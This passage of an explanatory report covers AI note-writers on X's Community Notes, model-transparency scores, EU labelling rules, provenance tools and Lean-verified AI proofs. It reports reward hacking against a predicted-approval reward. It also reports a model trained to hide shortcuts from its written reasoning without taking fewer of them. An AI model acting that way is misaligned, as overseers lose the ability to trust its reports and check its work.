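Li and colleagues call their version of this reinforcement learning from community feedback. The usual training on human preferences often relies on a small group of people who choose the better of two answers. The proposed method would draw on the much larger and more varied group that rates Community Notes:

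1. Developers train a separate model to predict how different types of raters would rate a draft note.
2. Software combines the predicted ratings into an expected note term.
3. The AI writer produces drafts, and training makes it more likely to write drafts with a high expected note term.

In the example above, 40 of the 50 raters liked each note, but Note A would earn the AI writer a reward of about 0.25 and Note B about 0.47. A method that rewarded average approval would score the two equally and teach the writer to please the majority.

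The reward is only a prediction of approval, and the AI writer could learn to exploit errors in that prediction. Li and colleagues also expect a writer trained this way to settle on bland notes that offend nobody. They suggest giving it extra reward for drafts that take a new approach or explore a different line of research.

They also imagine a second use for the ratings, in which a browser would show notes that people had already approved beside matching claims anywhere on the web. They reason that personal AI assistants may soon give everyone a different account of the news, fitted to what each person already believes. Notes worded the same for everyone could then serve as a common reference point. Such a system would need to recognize when an approved note fits a new claim, because showing a note about last year's registration deadline beside a claim about this year's would be worse than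 showing no note.

### How AI writers earn the right to propose notes

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on September 2, 2025. An AI writer is an automated account that proposes notes through an interface open to outside developers. X said at the launch that these accounts "must earn the ability to write notes", as BetaNews reported in *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. X also said they could lose that ability.

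The fullest description comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on a system they run and an AI writer of their own. But X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check many of the figures.

A new AI writer starts by submitting test notes that contributors do not rate. Software applies three tests to its 50 most recent ones:

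- **Working links:** at least 95% of the notes must contain web addresses that load.
- **No abuse:** a classifier must find at least 98% of the notes free of harassment and abuse.
- **Relevance and neutral wording:** a small model, trained on past notes and ratings, scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. The developers compare these scores with those of notes that people have found helpful. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the weakest fifth of those helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

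None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A false note with neutral wording and a working link to an irrelevant page could pass all three, so the system relies on raters to catch it. The tests mainly spare raters from reading broken, abusive or opinionated notes. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote. Of the 33 that did not publish, only five failed on relevance and neutral wording. Most of the rest either never submitted 50 notes or passed the tests but published nothing.

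After admission, the number of notes that an AI writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

The count covers recent notes, and its main 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people saw. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500.

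If a writer has 100 notes that count, with 18 rated helpful, 4 rated not helpful and the rest undecided, its hit rate is 14% and it may submit 170 notes a day. If four more of those notes were rated not helpful, the hit rate would fall to 10% and the limit to 50. The limit also falls to two a day if eight of the writer's last ten decided notes were rated not helpful, regardless of its longer record.

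These rules are stricter than the standard human writers meet. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% end up rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to about five notes a day.

### Where the posts come from

AI writers choose posts from four feeds that X fills based on what its users want checked. Users can request a note directly or show doubt in other ways, such as by asking Grok, X's chatbot, in a reply whether a post is true. X also considers whether a user's earlier requests led to helpful notes.

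| Feed | Signal needed | Posts a day | Median age of a post in the feed | Share of posts with a helpful human-written note that the feed contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several direct requests | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several direct requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | One direct request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

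Posts usually enter the largest feed first and reach the smaller ones as requests build up. A writer that waits for the small feed gets the most promising posts, but about ten hours late. The larger feeds contain many posts that need no note, and a careless writer would soon use up its quota there. X opens these larger feeds only to writers with at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of notes rated not helpful. For the largest feed, writers also need 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days.

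### How the Community Writer works

The most active AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, whose code is open. It uses the same public interface as outside developers and is subject to the same entry tests and quotas, although it runs several accounts. During the 28 days that Miller and colleagues studied, it submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day. That is nearly three times the daily cap for a single AI writer, so the cap seems to apply to each account separately.

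The Community Writer first chooses posts using a small model, which estimates whether each post is likely to end up with a helpful note, based on the post's text, its author's history and how much attention it is getting. The model discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. The software then handles the newest posts in each queue first, so that a backlog doesn't delay notes on them.

Two AI models draft the notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions about what makes a good note. The other model, CN Grok, needs only brief instructions because SpaceXAI trained it further on what contributors had found helpful, much as Li and colleagues had proposed. Both models can search the web and X, open pages and examine images. They can also decline to write a note if the post is not misleading or there is too little evidence. CN Grok also receives the sources that users most often suggested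 in their requests. Each model writes up to three drafts, and software keeps the best one from each.

The drafts then go through several filters. One is a version of Grok trained to predict whether contributors will find a note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, to avoid repeating a known mistake. A third, used only for posts with pictures or video, examines screenshots of the post and of every page the note cites. If the claim is that a photograph comes from an earlier event, the cited page must show exactly the same photograph. This filter directly tests whether the cited pages support the note, which the entry tests do not.

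In the largest feed, the whole process reduced 682,889 posts to 76,787 drafts, 8,981 submissions and 946 posts with a helpful note.

The Community Writer can also reconsider a new post after 45 minutes, when users may have added requests and suggestions. It drafts a new version of a submitted note if the note is still undecided after one hour, and again after three hours, but submits the new version only if a further filter finds a real improvement, such as a better source. In total, 35,993 attempts at revision led to 1,363 submissions.

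Finally, the software deletes notes that are likely to fail. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. It tracks ratings separately for raters on each side of the viewpoint line and those near the middle, so it can detect one-sided approval early. A deleted note still counts toward the writer's quota, but contributors no longer spend time on it.

People still decide which notes appear, but in these steps software removes most drafts before anyone rates them, because a model trained on earlier ratings predicts that they would fail. If contributors have tended to reject accurate notes on some subject, the filters will learn to block such notes, and contributors will have fewer chances to change their minds.

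### Results in June 2026

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes by AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes in those months. By June 2026, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes.

Miller and colleagues measured the Community Writer's results from June 2 to June 29, 2026, excluding Collaborative Notes, the experiment that Engadget described in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. The Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes that X showed publicly and received 55% of the views of shown notes, but it used only 22% of contributors' ratings. All other writers together used the remaining 78%, nearly four times as many ratings per shown note as the Community Writer.

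This is an advantage because contributors have limited time. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that. When contributors rated one of the Community Writer's notes, there was a 29% chance that X would later show it, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful human writers. The Community Writer's rate is higher partly because it deletes weak notes early, which people seldom do with their own. It also chooses posts where a model predicts success, while human contributors may work on disputed subjects where agreement is rare. The comparison does not adjust for these differences. It also measures success by approval, which SpaceXAI designed and trained the Community Writer to win, so it does not show how many of the notes were accurate.

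When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The daily number of shown notes from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with contributing to this rise, but there was no comparison group to show how many notes people would have written without AI writers.

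Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI writer. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That is probably true of some posts. On others, contributors may never have considered writing a note, or may have stopped trying because an AI writer so often proposes one first. Li and colleagues had feared this loss of human effort. The 30% is clearer evidence that, even with four feeds and a fast AI writer, people were still finding many misleading posts that no AI writer had tried to correct, often on subjects that were changing quickly or needed some knowledge of the context.

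## The case for openness and shared drafting

A contributor who rates a Community Note can approve or reject it but cannot change it. Suppose a note wrongly says that Arizona voters have five business days, rather than five calendar days, to fix a ballot signature, and only one rater knows the rule. That person can rate the note "not helpful", but the other ratings may easily outweigh theirs. If they could see the draft and its source page and submit a correction, later readers could get the right deadline.

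The main argument for openness is that people can correct what they can see being made. Someone who knows better can fix a mistake if they can see the work and have a way to change it, even if most readers never open a source and no large group agrees. Once someone fixes an outdated page, later answers that draw on it are also more likely to be right. Developers who expect outsiders to look at their work have more reason to be careful.

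Because X publishes the ratings and scoring code for Community Notes, Laprevotte could show that many undecided notes only needed more ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos could find a line of disagreement that the system does not account for. A chatbot's answer usually has no public history of changes and no place where people can post corrections for others to see.

Openness can mean that developers disclose how they built a model, that AI output carries a label, that people and AI models draft a text together, or that readers can trace a claim to its evidence. Some of these practices reveal very little about whether a particular answer is right.

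### What developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford and several other universities have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. It covers foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build many different products. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it has made enough information public.

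| Part of the Index | Example of a question | Indicators | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what went into the model | What were the five largest sources of licensed training data? | 34 | 9.2 |
| Model: what it is and how it performs | How much do the training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate it? | 30 | 13.8 |
| Downstream: how people use it and what rules apply | What standing instructions does it receive in at least one product? | 36 | 17.8 |

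The team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on their own practices. For six others, the team gathered public documents with help from an AI agent. The agent often found information that people had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert had to review everything it found. Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or disclose more before publication, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

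The final average was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released models for anyone to download but averaged only 30, so releasing a model did not guarantee openness about how it was made. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had already seen the answers.

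The fall from 58 exaggerates the decline, because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. A company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49.

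However, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats its finding that transparency declined. The scores apply to the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

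A high score on the Index is not evidence that a model's answers are accurate, because a company could disclose everything about a model that gets every deadline wrong. Few of the indicators would help a voter judge a particular answer, though they could help a researcher or regulator work out why a model keeps making the same mistake. Openness about a model's output can be useful even when its developer discloses little else. xAI came last in the Index, but its Grok models draft notes for a system in which anyone can download the notes and their ratings.

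### Labels and hidden marks

A label shows people that they are talking to an AI system or looking at something it made. A machine-readable mark carries similar information in a form software can detect. Both are a basic kind of provenance, a record of where a text or image came from and what was done to it.

A developer can put the mark in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content. This works for images and documents, but a screenshot or copied text usually loses the mark. A watermark is part of the content itself. In one common method for text, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model picks from one half slightly more often. Readers see ordinary prose, but a detector with the key can count how many words came from the favored half.

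If a person writes 200 words without the key, about 100 will fall in the favored half by chance. A text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark, because that many would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. A 20-word answer about a registration deadline is much harder to identify, because the same proportion, 14 words out of 20, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The model also has few words to choose from when it must name a particular date and office.

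The European Union now requires such marks under Article 50 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* separates the duties of providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from those of deployers, which use them.

Providers must:

- design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI
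- add machine-readable marks so that software can detect AI-generated or manipulated content.

Deployers must tell people when they expose them to:

- deepfakes
- AI-generated text on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control
- systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric features.

These rules took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that providers that break it can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and the EU's AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises. Companies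 can show compliance with the marking and labelling rules by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't follow it must show that their own methods are equally adequate.

Article 50 has a narrower purpose than making answers accurate. A chatbot carries the same label whether it gives the old Arizona rule or the new one, so the label cannot help a voter tell which is current. Under the exception for reviewed text, an editor who checks an AI-written voting guide can publish it without a label. That is reasonable if the editor takes responsibility for the guide, but the editor may still miss the word "business".

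A missing mark also proves little, because paraphrasing can weaken a watermark and people can run some downloadable models without one. When there is a mark, readers need a detector to find it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of someone who gets a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. Machine-readable marks are probably more useful to platforms, which can scan large amounts of content and add visible labels.

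### Drafting a note together

Shared drafting gives people a direct way to change what an AI model wrote. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes to Community Notes. Grok writes a first draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok can then revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. **Request.** A post claims that Arizona voters cannot fix a mismatched signature after election day. A contributor with a strong record of writing helpful notes flags it as potentially misleading.
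2. **Draft.** Grok examines the post, the replies, any pictures and the existing notes. It writes that voters have five business days and links to an old news article. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style or seem inaccurate, and Grok can try again up to ten times. This draft passes because the article supports it.
3. **Ratings and suggestions.** Six contributors rate the note, one more than the minimum for the bridging algorithm to score it. One of them explains that a temporary law changed the deadline to five calendar days and links to the state's page. The note's status is "needs more ratings".
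4. **Revision.** The system considers whether the facts have changed, whether to accept the suggestion and whether a new version would differ enough from the old one. Grok changes "business" to "calendar" and replaces the link. X tells the contributor that it accepted the suggestion.
5. **Re-rating.** The new version counts as a separate note, so people must rate it afresh. It may go through more revisions, and its status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

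The system replaces a note more readily if contributors have rated it not helpful. It rarely changes one they have rated helpful, unless it detects an inaccuracy. One informed person can therefore correct a note, but only if the software accepts the suggestion. On Wikipedia, the same person could usually edit the text directly.

De and colleagues studied every Collaborative Note up to May 5, 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They developed categories by reading a sample of suggestions, then had GPT-5.5 sort more than 10,000 suggestions into those categories. Its choices matched those of two human readers fairly closely.

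| What the suggestion does | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim in the note | 40.1% | "Incorrect – the full clip shows she talked about Israel." |
| Questions whether a note is needed or follows the rules | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Adds context or asks for it | 15.7% | "Can you point out the difference between net worth and cash?" |
| Criticizes a source | 7.3% | "Wikipedia is not a reliable source" |
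| Gives a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% | An accusation that the note defends a criminal |
| Objects to AI-written notes | 4.8% | "Stop doing AI notes." |
| Asks for changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | A request to put the sources on a new line |

Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing anyone could verify. The software appears to have filtered them fairly sensibly. It adopted, at least in part, 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of requests about wording or layout, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of personal opinions. These figures depend on the judgment of another AI model, a version of Grok, which compared each suggestion with the old and new notes.

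### Did the suggestions make notes better?

De and colleagues measured improvement by the bridging algorithm's note term. On average, a note's final version scored higher on this term than its first. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, although the score often fell at some point during revision.

A further analysis covered 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had scores for both versions. Scores rose about 0.085 more for revisions that adopted a challenge to a claim than for those that did not, after adjusting for the note's earlier score and the number of suggestions. This difference is about a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs to appear publicly. Revisions with suggestions from very active raters also gained slightly more, while those with suggestions from people at the political extremes gained slightly less. There was no clear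 difference between suggestions with and without a link or other verifiable details.

De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes notes more helpful, but their evidence doesn't fully separate its effect from other causes. The system is more likely to replace poorly rated notes, and some of those ratings will be unusually low by chance, so the next version would tend to score higher even if the suggestions added nothing. The study also compared each first draft with the best-scoring version, and the highest of several uncertain scores will usually be higher than the first. A stronger test would have Grok revise some notes without seeing the suggestions and compare the results. Higher ratings would still not prove that the notes were more accurate.

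Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes achieved helpful status and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A shortage of raters probably explains much of this gap. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Since X needs about ten ratings to show a note, at least half of the Collaborative Notes had little chance of appearing, however good they were.

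Revision makes this shortage worse. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a note's first version came back to rate its second, and by the fifth version the share had fallen to 21.7%. In the Arizona example, fixing one word could lose the note most of its raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward and notifying the people who gave them. Those ratings would have to be chosen carefully, because someone who liked the old deadline might not have checked the new one.

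Shared drafting did not attract many newcomers either, even though commenting on a draft is easier than writing a note from scratch. About 83% of the raters had already earned the right to write notes. They had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their political views were more polarized.

Collaborative Notes partly make up for their low success rate by often covering posts that have no other note. More than three quarters of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other proposed note, and about two thirds of the posts with a publicly shown Collaborative Note had no other helpful note. These posts may have been harder to correct, which would also help explain the low success rate, but De and colleagues did not measure their difficulty.

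### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Collaborative Notes let people correct one note at a time. *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would let readers follow claims across the whole internet, and gives rough estimates of their cost. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI.

The most ambitious of these tools would give each claim a provenance tree. Software would split a document into claims and trace each one through its citations, and through the citations in those sources, to the original evidence. Where a document cited nothing, the software would estimate where its claims came from. It would also score the reliability of each link and look for sources that cite one another in a circle. Readers could tap a claim to see a short summary or explore the full tree.

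For example, a chatbot might give Arizona's old deadline and cite a voter guide. The guide might rely on two news articles that both rely on a state handbook published before the temporary law. The reader would seem to have three sources that agree, but the tree would show that all three depend on one outdated document. Someone could then correct the guide and the articles, or at least attach a warning to them.

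Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building this, but warns that errors could accumulate as AI models work through the tree. If software identified each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get all five links in a chain right only about 77% of the time, assuming independent errors. The tool would be most useful once it covered much of the internet, so its developers would have to do a lot of work before learning whether people wanted it. Tracing citations is also fairly objective, but judging a source's credibility often isn't.

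A second proposal resembles Li and colleagues' idea of showing approved notes across the web, but AI models would write new notes for any page. Other models would predict readers' ratings so that notes could appear before the actual ratings arrived. This would solve some of X's problems with delay, but at first people would have to trust a prediction of human approval.

Forethought estimates that checking a tweet-length post might use about 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. At late-2025 prices, that would cost between 1 and 10 cents, or at most a hundredth of a cent per reader for a post with 1,000 readers. Constantly checking what one person reads would cost far more. In a related sketch, software checks every sentence for misleading rhetoric. If a person read 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences on each, and the software made five 1,000-token checks per sentence,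 it would use 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates that this would cost $1 or more, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with the most expensive models. It would therefore make more sense to check widely read pages once and share the results.

Forethought also proposes reliability records for public figures and organisations. Software would collect their past statements and check whether their factual claims matched primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. The record could show that someone is reliable on one subject and often wrong on another. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on the number of statements and how thoroughly the software checked them.

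People could dispute or manipulate such records. Many statements are too vague to score, and on controversial subjects people disagree about which sources to trust. A politician could protect a good score by making only dull claims or deleting old ones. People with poor scores might sue, attack the tool as biased or create a rival tool that rated them higher. Forethought suggests publishing the full method, letting users choose trusted sources and tracking who deletes statements. These measures would make the scores easier to challenge, but they would not settle what counts as true in a political dispute.

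The largest obstacle may be that most people would not look for these tools. Forethought therefore suggests building them into browsers and social networks, or starting with journalists and other experts whose work reaches many readers. It expects most of the benefit to come from a change in incentives. If misleading claims were easy to expose, people would have less to gain from making them, which would help even readers who never opened a provenance tree. This argument for openness is plausible, but it depends on wide adoption, and nobody has yet tested it at that scale.

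### What written reasoning can reveal

Tracing a claim is harder when it comes from an AI model. Forethought notes that tracing is easy if the system used retrieval, but otherwise may depend on how the system works and whether its operator cooperates. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might seem to fill this gap, and one indicator in the Transparency Index covers whether users can see those steps. For example, a model might write that it found two deadlines, compared the dates of the pages and chose the newer rule.

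But a model produces its written reasoning by the same process as its answer, and the reasoning may leave out what led to the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning made it mention them less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts. Unfaithful citations pose a similar problem.

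Written reasoning can still help people find mistakes. If the model writes that "five business days" means the same as "five calendar days", a reader can spot and correct the error. But reasoning without visible errors is much weaker evidence that the model did what it described.

Records made by ordinary software are more dependable for this purpose. A search system can log each query, the address of every page it opened, the time and the exact text it gave the model. The model does not write this log, so the model cannot leave anything out of it. The log would not show how the model used each page, but it could show that the system had retrieved only the outdated Arizona rule, even if the model wrote that it had checked the latest law.

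## The case for proof, experts and people who answer for the result

The remedies described so far leave the final judgment to readers and raters, who may not check the answer. People who hold the fourth view regard links, labels and votes as weak substitutes for a check that a wrong answer cannot pass. Where no such check exists, they want the answer to come from an expert who has something to lose by being wrong.

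Mathematics comes closest to having a decisive check, and in 2026 AI models began to use it on a large scale.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions and the theorem in this language, then the proof. Every step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, so the confident prose that misleads a chatbot's readers doesn't affect the result.

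Proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but Lean needs all of them, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. This used to make formal proofs very slow to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formal proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

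### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, they are:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

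For a larger table, both formulas go through every way of choosing one number from each row without using a column twice, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products, but the determinant has a shortcut that avoids listing them. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. VP is roughly the class of formulas that have such a shortcut using only addition and multiplication, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

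The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives Anthropic's result for a table with *n* rows. For some positive constant *c* and all large enough tables, the number of additions and multiplications is at least

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

A shortcut would need at most about *n*^*k* operations for some fixed *k*, which equals 2^(*k* × log *n*). However large *k* is, (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* × log *n*, so no such shortcut can work for all tables. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker because it has 5/4 in place of 4/3. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the best known method needs about 2^*n* operations, far more than either bound, so the minimum number of operations is still unknown.

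Anthropic's proof came as a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked it when Anthropic posted it. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, observes that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a much higher standard than journals normally require. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check without trusting Claude, Anthropic or a referee to have followed the logic. The lack of human review is therefore less of a reason to wait than it would be in most fields.

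### Whether the formal statement means what the theorem says

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the theorem as stated in ordinary language. For VP ≠ VNP, they have to read the Lean definitions of the permanent, of a computation and of its size. For example, the conjecture allows a computation to reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition had instead required the computation to recompute that result for each use, even a flawless proof would have established only a weaker theorem, about a more limited kind of computation.

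The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard wrote a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

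Gaps between papers and their Lean code are fairly common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

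AI models sometimes make this comparison too. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow some problems must be to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's paper, that AI models rather than checking software judged whether the Lean version matched the written proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

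The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how well the process can work. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers answered four questions about the proof within a day.

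| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

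Only the first question needed human judgment, and people had settled it before the proof existed. Other theorems are harder to state. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

The checking software can also contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This leaves very little room for an error in the logic, so a more realistic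 worry is that someone chose the wrong statement to prove.

### Solutions that already existed

A valid proof may also repeat earlier work, and Lean does not check the literature for existing solutions. Mathematicians had to do this themselves when AI models started working on the problems of Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them on a website, where commenters discuss whether a proposed solution is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős meant, and whether it has already been published.

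In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) recounts that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom's label "open" meant only that he knew of no solution.

The mathematics in those papers could be correct, and finding forgotten papers is useful work, but the claim that the solutions were new was false. A proof checker would have missed this, while Bloom, who knew the list and what its labels meant, spotted it quickly. According to Novaknown, the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

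A proof can also pass formal checking without crediting its sources. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognized their own arguments, uncited, in proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. Lean had certified every logical step of those proofs.

### Too many papers for the experts

Experts can judge novelty, credit and meaning, but few people are qualified to judge any given result, and AI models now produce results much faster than those people can read them. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

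Even before AI, experts did not read everything. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, admits to giving up on fully understanding some of the field's best-known proofs. Fortnow writes that readers sometimes have to trust the authors, as well as colleagues who have hopefully gone through the proof. That trust was reasonable when the authors had spent years on the argument and their careers depended on it. An author who asks an AI model for a paper may not have spent years on the argument or have a career that depends on it.

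The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, STOC will let each author submit at most five papers to the 2027 conference. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

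These rules make authors share the work of checking. Someone who submits a careless paper now does so in public and uses up one of five places. The video is a rough test of understanding, though an author could rehearse a script that an AI model wrote. The rules have not kept submissions down. STOC's two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 its public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

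ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has also limited submissions for 2027. Authors may submit up to 20 papers, but those who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one. The lower limit saves reviewers' time by relying on an author's record, but it prevents a newcomer with two good papers from submitting both.

### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

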